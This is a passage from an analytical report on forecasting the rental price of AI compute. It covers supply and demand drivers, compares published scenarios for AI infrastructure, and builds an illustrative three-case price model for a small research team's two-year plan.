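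The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by IBTimes UK, blames the high rents of 2026 on limited electricity, because companies that have the chips cannot always switch them on. Galabov also lists power and the grid among the limits on supply. The consultancy BCG puts data-centre vacancy at 1% and says that customers have committed to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. These figures are good evidence of a shortage of sites, although very high demand alone could also fill data centres. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that builders cannot speed up grid construction to match the growth of computing.

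A shortage of power can also push old chips out of service. Rubin moves about 2.2 times as much data per watt as an H100, so an owner who cannot get more electricity will eventually do better to replace H100s with newer machines. Matsuoka expects owners to replace them on schedule if memory prices return to normal and to delay if chips stay expensive. A small team that relies on cheap, older chips could therefore find fewer of them even in a year when total capacity grows quickly.

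Local opposition affects the same bottleneck. World Journal describes growing hostility to data centres in the United States and a series of bills, mostly from Democrats, to restrict or pause their construction. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chips to rent, but the article suggests that new restrictions might also release companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI from enormous building contracts they no longer want. If so, supply and demand would both shrink, and the effect on rents would depend on which shrank more.

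### Credit for neoclouds

Neoclouds repay their loans from the rent they collect. CoreWeave, one of the largest, planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and owed more than $46 billion at the end of September, according to the Greek business site Newmoney.gr. In October the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose above 16%. The price of insuring its debt implied a nearly two-thirds chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier, according to CzechCrunch's *Bývalí těžaři krypta pohánějí AI revoluci*.

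In the cost table, raising the interest rate from 10% to 16% adds $0.29 an hour. That probably overstates what CoreWeave pays, since a bond yield is what investors demand on existing debt, and lenders often accept a lower rate when a customer with good credit has signed the lease. The bigger risk for buyers is that lenders pull back and some of the chips never arrive. Martina Raveni, an analyst at GlobalData, says in IT-Online that neoclouds need tens of billions of dollars, most of it borrowed, to deliver what they have already sold.

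A credit crisis can lower rents at first and raise them later. A neocloud in trouble still has its chips, and it will rent them for almost anything above running costs to keep paying the bank, so its customers might get a few months of low prices. But it doesn't buy the chips it would have added the following year, and rents then rise if demand has held up. An adverse case that includes a credit crisis has to state when the crisis begins, because it would affect teams that buy early very differently from teams that buy late.

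Credit is not really a separate cause either. Suppliers finance some of the neoclouds' growth, and Raveni warns that if demand for AI slows, chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all lose money at once. Waters (2026) says in a personal newsletter, *The Pump Before the Dump*, that in November Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding other finance.

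### Export and trade rules

The American rule of November 2026 freed chips in South-East Asia and made them scarcer in China. Even within China, the effect of export rules on prices varies by chip. In October, the lowest rent for an A100 in the Yangtze delta rose by 8.6% in one day, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. Meanwhile, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules was getting cheaper as more of it arrived. Buyers there had begun to sign long contracts mainly to secure chips rather than, as before, to protect themselves against price changes.

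Tariffs would raise the purchase price of new machines. An illustrative 25% tariff on a complete B200 system would add $0.43 an hour to a buyer's costs. Rents for existing machines would not necessarily rise at first, but their owners would face less competition from new ones.

Governments can limit access to models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to a newly released frontier model, and it lifted the restriction on 30 June. A foreign research team that depended on that model could have lost eighteen days even if it had money and a supplier.

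### Long contracts by large laboratories

Large AI companies lease chips for four or five years, often before the data centre exists. SemiAnalysis describes typical deals of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, equivalent to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds. These companies also renewed leases on their old H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market, and took some shorter contracts to add to the capacity they were already installing.

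Small buyers compete for whatever chips the laboratories leave, and that amount can change very fast. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories hold 90 of every 100 chips and everybody else shares ten. If the laboratories want 5% more and no new chips arrive, they take 4.5 of the ten, and the others lose almost half their supply. The others' supply grows by almost half if the laboratories instead release 5% of theirs. This is why SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract price as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, and why total capacity is a poor guide to what a university group can rent.

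BCG cites an estimate that some companies use as little as 5% of the capacity in the clusters they rent or own, though the leading laboratories probably use a much larger share. Buyers keep idle chips because running short would cost them more. Resale could quickly return much of this capacity to the market, and the reports from early December may be the first signs of that. Outsiders generally learn of such a change when waiting times change or when holders suddenly offer spare machines.

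### Five tests for a driver

Three cases cannot vary seven or eight drivers separately and remain readable. Five tests help to decide which drivers should distinguish the cases and how to handle the rest.

*Effect* is how much the buyer's price or waiting time would change if the driver moved across its plausible range. The price of electricity has too little effect to define the cases, since even doubling it would change the buyer's price by less than the usual differences between providers.

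*Uncertainty* means uncertainty within the planning horizon. Even a very important driver should have the same value in all three cases if it is unlikely to change before the money runs out. For example, a one-year plan should use the same factory capacity in all three.

*Independence* between drivers prevents the same cause from being counted twice. An adverse case might combine strong demand, heavy booking by laboratories and full data centres, but these overlap so much that they amount to perhaps one and a half separate bad events. A planner who treats them as three independent events may think the case less likely than it is.

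*Observability* means that someone publishes a figure often enough to be useful. A team can follow memory prices every quarter and bond yields every day, but it can't see how many idle chips a laboratory is holding.

*Lead time* is the delay between a change in the driver and a change in what the buyer pays. A team has less warning when the delay is short, so it needs a plan ready before the driver changes.

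The five tests serve different purposes, so adding up their scores would be a mistake. A driver that fails on effect or uncertainty cannot usefully separate the cases, however easy it is to observe. Failing on independence is a reason to merge a driver with another. The last two tests help a team decide what to monitor and how early to act. The table rates the drivers on all five tests for a team that rents chips in the United States and plans one to two years ahead. The ratings are judgements based on evidence from 2026, and several would be different for a team in Shenzhen.

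| Driver | Effect on the buyer | Uncertainty | Independence | What a team can observe | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, net of efficiency | Large, either way | High | Fairly high | Token volumes, AI companies' revenue | Weeks |
| Memory chips | Large, mainly through deliveries | Medium | Medium: AI demand causes much of the shortage | Quarterly contract prices | Months |
| Advanced wafers and packaging | Large | Low in year one, then medium | Low: limits the same chips as memory | Chip makers' statements on capacity | A year or more |
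| Electricity price | Small | Medium | High | Published tariffs | Short |
| Grid connections and local opposition | Large for new capacity | Medium | Fairly high | Connection dates, bills, local votes | Months to years |
| Credit for neoclouds | Large, but changes direction | High | Low: follows demand | Bond yields, new loans | Months |
| Export and trade rules | Varies by place and chip | High | Fairly high | Published rules, with little warning | Days to months |
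| Laboratories' long contracts | Very large for small buyers | High | Low: follows demand | Waiting times, resale offers | Weeks to months |

### Reducing the list to two

Most of the drivers that pass the first two tests change either how much compute everyone wants or how much there is to rent. A planner can therefore build the cases from two composite drivers.

Demand growth is the yearly increase in the total compute buyers would want at today's prices, after efficiency gains. It includes the laboratories' needs. Usable supply growth is the yearly increase in working capacity, in H100-equivalents, that owners can power, finance and legally rent out in the buyer's market, minus the chips they retire. Memory, wafers, grid connections, credit and export rules all affect it.

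Usable capacity requires memory, wafers, credit and grid connections all at once. Suppose that memory and wafers would allow capacity to grow by 50% in a year, credit by 40% and grid connections by 30%. Capacity would then grow by about 30%, and extra memory would not change that. The planner has to estimate the tightest limit and should expect it to change over time. In early 2026 it seems to have been memory and server prices in some places and electricity in others.

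Matsuoka compares demand with capacity in nearly this form, and it underlies the five scenarios in his paper. His 2027 figures give a sense of how the two drivers interact if the market starts in balance. With capacity up 45% and 30% less data per token:

- If token use grows 1.5 times, about 28% of capacity stands idle.
- If it doubles, demand and capacity roughly match.
- If it grows 2.5 times, buyers want about 21% more than exists.

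Supply matters as much. If token use doubles but delays hold capacity growth to 30%, the market moves from rough balance to an 8% shortage. Compute was short for much of 2026, so the true starting point may have been tighter than Matsuoka's.

The two composites are not independent, because neoclouds order more chips when rents are high and their lenders become more cautious when demand slumps. This would be a serious problem over five or ten years, but over one or two, grid connections and factories respond so slowly that strong demand can easily coincide with slow supply growth, as it did in 2026. Credit reacts sooner than the other supply drivers, so treating it as separate from demand is harder to justify. A favourable case that combines collapsing demand with rapid supply growth should include an explanation of who is still lending.

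### What the reduction loses

To get a price from the growth rates of supply and demand, the planner also needs to assume how strongly rents respond to a shortage. A 20% shortage might raise rents by a quarter or triple them, depending on how badly the last few buyers need the chips. SemiAnalysis's view in April and the budget caps in June suggest very different responses.

The composites also treat compute as one pool, although rents in November 2026 moved differently by chip and country. A team that needs a particular chip in a particular country should check that the general case fits that market.

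A composite figure also hides the cause of a shortage, which helps indicate how long it will last. If supply grows by only 25% because of a memory shortage, growth could stay slow until new factories open, but if the cause is a delayed product launch, it might recover within six months. The two situations would justify different decisions about signing a long contract, so each case should state what is holding supply back in a line or two beneath the composite figure.

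For a small buyer, the most serious omission from a case based only on supply and demand is who gets the chips. Supply and demand could grow in step while the laboratories take all the new capacity, or a glut could begin among the laboratories and reach small customers only months later, through resale. A two-driver case would show a balanced market in both situations. Each case therefore needs to include, separately from the price, how much capacity is open to a buyer of the team's size and how long that buyer would have to wait.

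## What do published scenarios of AI compute assume, and what do they leave out?

Consultants, banks, researchers and an international agency have all published scenarios for the growth of AI infrastructure. Most were designed to estimate how much money, electricity or hardware the industry would need. None of the six sets compared here includes the future hourly cost of renting a chip, which a team that rents a few dozen chips needs for planning.

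### What the authors projected

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025) estimates that companies will have to invest $3.7 trillion, $5.2 trillion or $7.9 trillion in AI data centres by 2030, depending mainly on demand. These investments would add 78, 125 and 205 gigawatts of capacity respectively.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, published *Energy demand from AI* that month, with four cases for the electricity used by all data centres. In the Base Case, use more than doubles between 2024 and 2030, to 945 terawatt-hours, and reaches about 1,200 by 2035. The 2035 figure is more than 1,700 in the Lift-Off Case, about 970 in the High Efficiency Case and about 700 in the Headwinds Case.

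Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so the research group Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed such limits. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the number of notable models above 10²⁶ training operations by 2030 at 61 in a conservative case, 235 in a median case and 528 in an aggressive case.

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis, starts from a baseline of $7.6 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2031 and examines which assumptions would change it most. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives only one path. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress by the end of 2027. Matsuoka, cited in the previous section, presents five scenarios and, unlike the others, gives each a probability.

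| Set | What varies | Main output | Probabilities of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Demand, with supply problems in the low case | Investment and gigawatts | None |
| IEA | Adoption, efficiency and bottlenecks | Electricity use | None |
| Epoch AI | Largest training investment, number of models, number near the largest | Count of models | None, but 80% ranges within each case |
| Lee and Greenbaum | Chip life, building costs, type of chip, delays | Investment | None |
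| Dean | Nothing | Stock of chips, spending, cost of ownership | None |
| Matsuoka | Token demand, token prices, memory prices | Share of capacity in use, cost of moving data | 25%, 20%, 18%, 25% and 12% |

Dean and Matsuoka come closest to estimating a price, because both estimate what a chip costs its owner, but rent can be far above or below that cost. Other scenarios also often give their results in gigawatts. For example, a UK government evidence annex cites a McKinsey projection that British demand will grow from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 by 2035.

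### Why high investment can mean cheap or expensive compute

A planner can't tell from a total of $7.9 trillion whether companies are building more data centres than their customers need or building because customers are already waiting for capacity. Overbuilding leaves chips idle and pushes rents down. If customers are already waiting, rents stay high until the new capacity catches up.

Investment can also be high because each chip is expensive. For example, $1 trillion would buy 20 million chips at $50,000 each, but only 12.5 million at $80,000. Builders also spend the money well before the chips are in use. Lee and Greenbaum call the growth of this delay "elongation" and blame it on grid queues, permits, skilled labour and slow equipment deliveries. During the delay, investment figures are high but renters still can't find chips.

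Matsuoka holds announced capacity fixed and varies only the growth of demand, to show how much depends on it. If token use grows sixfold a year at first and is still doubling each year by 2030, buyers want twenty times the available capacity by 2031. If it grows steadily at 2.2 times a year, nearly all capacity is in use through 2027 and the market then tightens. If growth slows from threefold in 2026 to almost nothing by 2030, less than 60% of capacity is in use that year. In his worst case, demand peaks in 2027 and the market crashes a year later. Because capacity is fixed, the scenarios leave out how builders respond to changes in demand, which he acknowledges they would eventually do.

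The low cases are just as ambiguous. McKinsey describes its $3.7 trillion case as one of constrained demand, but also attributes the lower investment to supply-chain problems and geopolitical uncertainty. Weak demand would make compute cheaper, while a shortage of parts would make it more expensive. The IEA's Headwinds Case likewise combines slow adoption with a tight supply chain, and its Lift-Off Case combines fast adoption with a resilient one. Supply and demand move in the same direction in both cases, so rents could rise or fall. These combinations make sense for planning power stations, which mainly requires knowing how many data centres will open.

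Dividing McKinsey's investment by the gigawatts added doesn't give a usable price for compute, because the investment includes replacing AI chips every four years, according to McKinsey's notes as reproduced in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). Replacement costs money without adding capacity, and it probably makes up a larger part of the total when growth is slow. Investment per added gigawatt is about $47 billion in the low case, $42 billion in the middle case and $39 billion in the high case, but this difference doesn't show that faster growth makes compute cheaper.

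A change in price can leave total investment unchanged. If chips become 20% cheaper and companies buy 25% more of them, total investment stays the same, though a renter may well pay less. Lee and Greenbaum ask whether buyers spend less when compute gets cheaper or use more of it, and their baseline is closer to the second assumption.

For similar reasons, a factor that has little effect on the industry's total can still matter to a renter. Lee and Greenbaum find that changing the amount of memory per chip by 25% would only modestly change the $7.6 trillion, and they expect swings in memory prices to matter little in the long run. Matsuoka treats memory prices as one of the main uncertainties. Matsuoka's approach is more useful for a team with a two-year grant, because a temporary shortage could last as long as the grant.

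Lee and Greenbaum consider the life of a chip the biggest influence on total investment. They price a Rubin chip at $80,500, including its share of the server, which is $2.30 an hour over four years of continuous use, or $1.53 over six. They note that rental prices for old chips in 2026 suggested lives of five or six years, but that the shortage could have raised those prices.

### How the projections compare with events

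The IEA's projection of data-centre electricity use has held up well so far. Use grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's expectations, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raised the projection for 2030 only from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours. In November 2026 the agency raised it again to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

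Compute rents were much less steady. One-year H100 contracts got cheaper until October 2025, then became much more expensive. A planner who had known the electricity figures for both years in advance could not have predicted this from them.

*The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, a peer reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report, identifies a lower near-term Lift-Off Case as the agency's only significant revision. The IEA explains that bottlenecks, including a memory shortage it expects to last at least until the end of 2027, had made very rapid growth less likely. Slower growth in electricity use may help grid operators, but the same bottlenecks helped to make 2026 an adverse year for anyone renting chips.

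It is harder to tell which of McKinsey's cases is coming true. Without its 2031 figure, Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is about $6 trillion for 2026 to 2030. Adding the $565 billion invested in data centres in 2025 gives about $6.6 trillion for McKinsey's six years, halfway between its middle and high cases. But in November 2026 the IEA expected only about $4 trillion more by 2030, Asianet Newsable reports. That is about a third less than the baseline, though the totals cover somewhat different things, which may explain part of the gap. With forecasts this far apart, a small buyer should be wary of using them to infer prices.

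Dean projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or by a factor of roughly 2.25 a year. He expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the bottlenecks, with each growing by a factor of about 1.65 a year after allowing for harder manufacturing. The rest of the growth would come from more efficient chips. He was right about the bottlenecks, which the IEA was still reporting in late 2026.

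His cost forecasts look too optimistic, at least as a guide to rents. He expected the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. He counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, and on that basis Silicon Data's B200 rents rose from just under $2 per H100-equivalent hour in January 2026 to $2.34 in October. Owners' costs may still have fallen as he expected, with the savings adding to their profits instead of lowering rents.

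Epoch AI also has no case in which chips are unusually expensive. Its three cases vary how much developers invest in the largest training cluster (from $30 billion to $1 trillion in 2030), but all use the same range of estimates for hardware price-performance. This was reasonable for counting models, since investment affects the count far more. The cases imply about 10, 30 or 80 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, so they can soon be checked against the actual number.

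### Matsuoka's five scenarios

Matsuoka asked whether the owners of new data centres would earn back what they paid. Rents depend partly on the answer, so his scenarios are more useful to a renter than investment totals. He does not project rents, so the last column below is inferred from his descriptions.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens | Likely effect on rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Landlord Oligopoly | 25% | Demand roughly keeps pace with capacity, and owners of older, paid-off chips set prices | Low for old chips, less clear for new ones |
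| Jevons Absorption | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5 times a year and fills the new capacity | High, with chips hard to find |
| System-Layer Re-differentiation | 18% | The best models keep their high prices, and profits move to the software built around models | Moderate, since chip owners earn modest returns |
| Commoditization Crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7 times a year, or the prices of the best models collapse | Low, at least until owners stop building |
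| Geopolitical Bifurcation | 12% | Export controls extend to models and divide the market | Different in each country |

Token use has to roughly double every year for new data centres to pay for themselves, as the demand figures in the previous section implied. Matsuoka considers the industry solvent if at least 90% of capacity is in use in 2029. He thinks this requires token use to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year for four years. If it grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, about 45% of capacity would be in use by 2029.

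The result depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves. The growth threshold is 1.6 times if the data needed per token falls by 15% a year instead of 30%, and 2.4 times if it falls by 45%. Matsuoka considers a slowdown in efficiency gains the strongest argument against his own warnings, because one of the main ways to save memory is already close to its theoretical limit. Rapid gains would hurt chip owners but help renters, who would get more work from each hour and might also pay less for it.

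Owners also need enough customers who will pay for the best models. On Matsuoka's assumptions, each chip in a GB300, a system built around B300 chips, costs about $2.76 an hour over four years if bought in 2026. The chip would earn about $6.34 an hour selling only premium tokens, if their prices hold up, but $1.11 selling only ordinary ones. The owner breaks even if 31% of the tokens are premium, whereas Matsuoka thinks 10% to 20% is realistic. Chips bought in 2027 break even at only 8% to 11%, and pay for themselves in every variant he tries. Those bought in 2028 or 2029 may need as much as 38% if memory stays expensive and premium prices fall along with ordinary ones.

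The model is far from predicting actual rents. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for about $7.19 an hour, more than Matsuoka assumes it could earn even if every token were premium. Some customers may have been serving tokens more efficiently or selling them for more than he assumes. Others were probably training models or doing research, and the value of an hour spent on that work can't be judged from token prices.

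He adds two possible paths for memory prices. A new chip costs $64,000 by 2029 if memory prices return to normal in 2028, and $86,000 if they stay high until 2030. On the second path, owners would delay replacing older chips, which would hold down the price of ordinary tokens, and a renter might find old chips plentiful and new ones expensive. In 2026, though, demand was so strong that old chips became expensive too.

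### How much weight the probabilities can bear

Matsuoka's probabilities are one author's judgement. Over five rounds he raised the chance of a crash from 15% to 30%, then lowered it to 25% because only a few weeks of data supported the higher figure. He discloses that he developed the models, charts and drafts with Anthropic's Claude, and he credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with review comments, including advice to temper the probabilities. He notes that the paper covers both companies' prospects, and he takes responsibility for all its judgements.

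Readers can recalculate the threshold from Matsuoka's stated assumptions, but not the 25%, so the AI assistance matters more for the 25%. The scenarios also overlap, since he says export controls could arrive within several of the others. If the last column of the table is right, only 45% of his probability is on scenarios with a clear direction for rents in general (20% high, 25% low). In the other 55%, the direction depends on the chip, the country or details he leaves open.

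Events since July have not shown which of Matsuoka's scenarios is happening. He wanted two quarters of new data before deciding whether companies' efforts to use fewer tokens had really slowed demand. His signal for a crash is two quarters in a row in which token use grows at less than 1.7 times a year while the best models start to get cheaper. H100 rents in October were still close to their August level, which suggests that demand had not collapsed. Investors were less confident, and Asianet Newsable reported in November that a fund of neocloud shares had lost more than 43% of its value in 2026. Both facts fit his landlord scenario, in which neoclouds struggle even though people still need chips, but they also fit the early months of several others.

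### Who gets the chips

Only Dean projects how the world's compute will be divided among its users. He expects the leading AI companies' share to grow rapidly, and the share of American users outside the big AI developers to fall from 23% at the end of 2024 to 11% at the end of 2027.

Even with a smaller share, these users would have more than five times as much compute, because the world total would grow from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 100 million three years later. Their part of it would rise from about 2 million to 11 million. But if the other users in a research team's group want ten times as much compute by then, the team will still struggle to find chips. Dean does not estimate how much those users will want or how long they will have to wait.

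## How is a three-case set for compute prices built, step by step?

None of the published sets gives a rental price, so a small buyer who wants a set that does has to build it. This example follows a research team that rents a few dozen chips in the United States and whose plan covers the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, and are round so that readers can redo the arithmetic with other values.

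### Fix the buyer, the unit and the horizon

Which decisions belong in the cases depends on who the buyer is. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, separates the decisions of a scenario's users from everyone else's. A planner can treat other people's decisions as uncertain events outside the users' control. The users' own decisions should stay out of the scenarios, because the scenarios exist to inform those decisions. A laboratory's lease of 50,000 more chips therefore belongs in a case, while the team's own one-year contract is tested against all three cases. The team can also take the market price as given, because the few dozen chips it needs are too few to affect the price.

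The unit is one H100-equivalent hour, rented on demand from a neocloud, and the starting price is $2.80. This is close to two measures from October 2026, Silicon Data's H100 price of $2.77 and the index of completed rentals at $2.74. A team that pays advertised rates should start higher, since the median advertised rate that month was $3.53. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, as in Dean's forecast, $2.80 corresponds to $7.00 for a B200-hour. Silicon Data's B200 price in October was $5.86, and Nebius was advertising $8.50, so the starting price is uncertain by about a fifth.

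The scenarios cover two years, about the length of a grant. Davis, describing how Shell works, advises planners to focus on decisions in the next one to three years, even when their scenarios run much further. This team's scenarios and decisions cover almost the same period, but it will have to make most of its contract decisions in 2027, long before it learns the price at the end of 2028.

### Set demand and supply together

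The cases use the two composite drivers, demand growth (D) and usable supply growth (S). D is the factor by which the compute that buyers want would grow over the two years if the price stayed at $2.80, and S is the same factor for the capacity that owners would offer. Both assume a fixed price because the price rule below adds the response to price changes. Using a supply forecast that already assumes high rents will attract more chips would count that response twice.

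Van Vuuren and Riahi contrast two ways of choosing such values. A modeller can estimate a best guess and a range for every input and combine them into a probability range for the result, or start with a story about the main uncertainties and choose input values that fit it. A three-case set takes the second approach, as the Centre for Future Generations did for the largest AI training runs. It assumed that the compute used in these runs would at first grow 2.5 times a year in scenarios where progress stalls and 3.5 times a year in those where it takes off, with growth slowing sooner in the stalled ones. The centre departed from these rates where the story required it, for example by slowing growth after an invasion of Taiwan.

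The centre began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine. It left out chip supply and a Taiwan crisis because it saw them as causes of the developments it wanted to study. A compute planner would rank both near the top, which is a good reason not to use another organisation's list of factors unchanged.

| Illustrative inputs, end of 2026 to end of 2028 | Favourable | Base | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
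| Demand at an unchanged price (D) | ×3 | ×4 | ×5 |
| The same, per year | ×1.73 | ×2 | ×2.24 |
| Supply at an unchanged price (S) | ×6 | ×4 | ×2.5 |
| The same, per year | ×2.45 | ×2 | ×1.58 |

Dean's projection would multiply the world's stock of chips by about five over two years, whereas the announced plans that Matsuoka used would only double capacity in 2027 and 2028. The two estimates measure capacity differently, and the base case's factor of four lies between them. An error that changes demand and supply by the same factor does not affect the price, which depends only on the ratio of D to S.

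### Turn the growth factors into a price

Let P be the price relative to today's, so that P = 1 means $2.80 and P = 2 means $5.60. Buyers want less when compute is expensive, and owners offer more. Suppose that a 1% rise in price reduces the amount buyers want by about a% and increases the amount owners offer by about b%. Measured against today's quantity, the two amounts are then:

demand = D × P^(−a)

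supply = S × P^b

The price settles where they are equal:

D × P^(−a) = S × P^b

Multiplying both sides by P^a and dividing by S gives P^(a+b) = D/S, and therefore:

P = (D/S)^(1/(a+b))

If a + b = 1, the price is multiplied by the ratio of D to S. In the base case the ratio is 4/4, and the price stays at $2.80. In the adverse case it is 5/2.5, and the price doubles to $5.60. In the favourable case it is 3/6, and the price halves to $1.40.

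The rule assumes the market starts in balance. If buyers at the end of 2026 already want 10% more than they can get at $2.80, all three prices should be 10% higher.

The sum a + b is the weakest number in the example. It is an assumption, not a measurement, and the outer cases depend heavily on it:

| a + b (illustrative) | Favourable | Base | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.70 | $2.80 | $11.20 |
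| 1 | $1.40 | $2.80 | $5.60 |
| 1.5 | $1.76 | $2.80 | $4.44 |
| 2 | $1.98 | $2.80 | $3.96 |

A low sum means that neither buyers nor owners respond much to price, so the price has to move a long way before supply matches demand. If owners can supply only 80% of what buyers want at today's price, a sum of 1 raises the price by a quarter, and a sum of 0.2 triples it. A sum as low as 0.2 is believable over a few weeks, when nobody can build anything and a customer in the middle of a project will pay almost any price. The sum should be larger over two years, because people have time to adapt.

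The sum of a and b could reasonably be set above 1. If renters respond to cheaper compute as buyers do in Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, using more but spending about the same in total, a alone is about 1, and any response from owners raises the sum. The example would then overstate how far prices would move. But if memory factories and grid connections fix supply until 2029 whatever the price, b is close to zero and a sum of 1 is about right. A planner with no strong opinion could calculate the outer prices with sums of 0.5 and 2 and see whether any decision changes.

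### Write down what happens in each case

In the *base case*, people hand longer tasks to AI agents, and demand for compute doubles every year even though engineers keep reducing the compute each task needs. New memory factories open in late 2027 and 2028, just in time for supply to keep pace. Newer chips do more work per dollar of purchase price, but they remain scarce enough for owners to keep the benefit.

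The example's base case keeps the price flat, which assumes that the scarcity of 2026 lasts, in a milder form, for two more years. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because two more years of the long-run fall in the price of computing power, at about 30% a year, would take $2.80 to $1.37, almost exactly the favourable case. A planner who doubts that the scarcity will last should raise S in the base case, since owners would install more chips at the same rent as chips get cheaper.

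In the *adverse case*, the use of agents grows faster than engineers can make them cheaper to run. The large laboratories renew the leases on their old chips and book new data centres before they open. Memory remains the tightest limit on supply throughout 2027, and late grid connections become the tightest limit in 2028. Some neoclouds cancel their orders because they cannot borrow.

The *favourable case* needs an explanation of who pays for a sixfold increase in supply while demand disappoints. In this case, the largest cloud companies and laboratories order most of the chips in early 2027, when demand still looks strong, and pay for them mainly from their own revenue. Memory becomes easier to get sooner than its makers expected. In 2028 many employers cap what their staff may spend on AI, more efficient models handle much of the remaining work, and the laboratories sublet the compute they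 don't need. The result is a glut of compute, even though demand has tripled by the end of the year.

### Set availability separately

The price rule finds the price at which buyers want exactly what owners offer, so in its world nobody waits. In the spring of 2026 people waited for months, so the planner has to add availability by judgement:

| Illustrative availability for a small buyer | Favourable | Base | Adverse |
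|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the order available on the date needed | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Wait for the rest | None | One month | Four months |

*Global-Change Scenarios* lists, among the basic decisions in designing a set, whether to combine extreme values of several characteristics or pair an extreme value of one with middling values of the others. The adverse case here combines the high price with the long wait because the same shortage causes both. But laboratories could also take all the new capacity under long contracts while hourly prices hardly moved, leaving small buyers with the base-case price and the adverse-case wait. A team with fixed deadlines should check how that combination would affect its schedule.

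### Check the cases for consistency

With three values for each driver there are nine combinations, and the set uses only three of them. The Centre for Future Generations checked its own combinations by looking at pairs and triplets of factors before it considered whole scenarios. With two drivers, the whole grid fits in a small table:

| Illustrative price at the end of 2028 | Supply ×2.5 | Supply ×4 | Supply ×6 |
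|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ×3 | $3.36 | $2.10 | **$1.40** |
| Demand ×4 | $4.48 | **$2.80** | $1.87 |
| Demand ×5 | **$5.60** | $3.50 | $2.33 |

The adverse and favourable cases are the two most extreme corners. In the bottom right corner, demand booms but compute still gets cheaper than in the base case because builders build too much. In the top left corner, demand is weak and compute gets more expensive. If strong demand usually leads to more supply, the bottom right and top left corners are more likely than the adverse and favourable cases. A planner who believes that should choose less extreme supply values for those two cases. The example keeps the extreme values because factories and grid connections respond slowly to demand within two years.

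Each price must also be consistent with how chip owners would respond to it. In the favourable case, $1.40 per H100-equivalent hour means a B200 rents for $3.50 an hour. That is above the basic ownership cost of $2.07 but below the roughly $4.00 needed by an owner with expensive loans and idle machines. Many neoclouds would lose money and stop buying chips, so the price probably could not stay at $1.40 for years. The adverse price corresponds to $14 for a B200-hour, which some buyers were competing to pay for spot capacity at Amazon in 2026. At that price, owners would install every chip they could get, so the adverse case is consistent only if physical limits or a refusal by lenders prevents them from adding enough capacity to bring prices down.

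Total spending is another check, but calculating it requires separate values for a and b. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the amount of compute in use grows 3.1 times in the adverse case and 4.9 times in the favourable one. Multiplying these figures by the change in price shows that customers' total spending on rented compute grows 6.2 times in the adverse case and 2.4 times in the favourable one. The planner should ask whether customers could afford to spend six times as much within two years. If not, demand of ×5 is too high, or a is larger than 0.7.

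Inputs that aren't meant to distinguish the cases should have the same value in all three. In the example, these are the electricity price, the rental type and the conversion of 2.5 H100s to one B200. If the adverse case used hourly rates and the favourable case used one-year contracts, part of the gap between them would come from the rental type.

### Should the cases have probabilities?

Each of the three cases now has a price and a story, and a finance director will probably ask how likely each one is. Planners have argued for decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

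Scenario planners in Wack's tradition don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, because they worry that a manager who sees 60% beside one scenario will stop thinking about the others. *The Essence of Scenarios*, a book about Shell's practice, has a chapter called "Plausible, Not Probable".

The best-known dispute over whether to say which scenario is most likely took place in climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions and refused to call any of them the most likely. The following May, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), arguing that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain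 climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

Their position has some merit, because emissions a century from now depend on inventions and political choices, and nobody has useful data on how often these occur. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004) describes how researchers have nevertheless estimated probabilities, either by counting how often a result occurs across many models or by running judgements about key inputs through one model. These methods help identify which uncertainties matter most. But decision-makers may have good reason to expect this century to differ from the last, which would make past trends a poor basis for these probabilities.

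Putting probabilities on emissions scenarios is also difficult because governments use the scenarios to decide how much to cut emissions. Anyone who assigns a probability to a scenario is therefore partly predicting the decision that the scenario is meant to inform. *Global-Change Scenarios* discusses this circularity at length, but as a problem of how to represent decisions in scenarios, not as an argument against probabilities.

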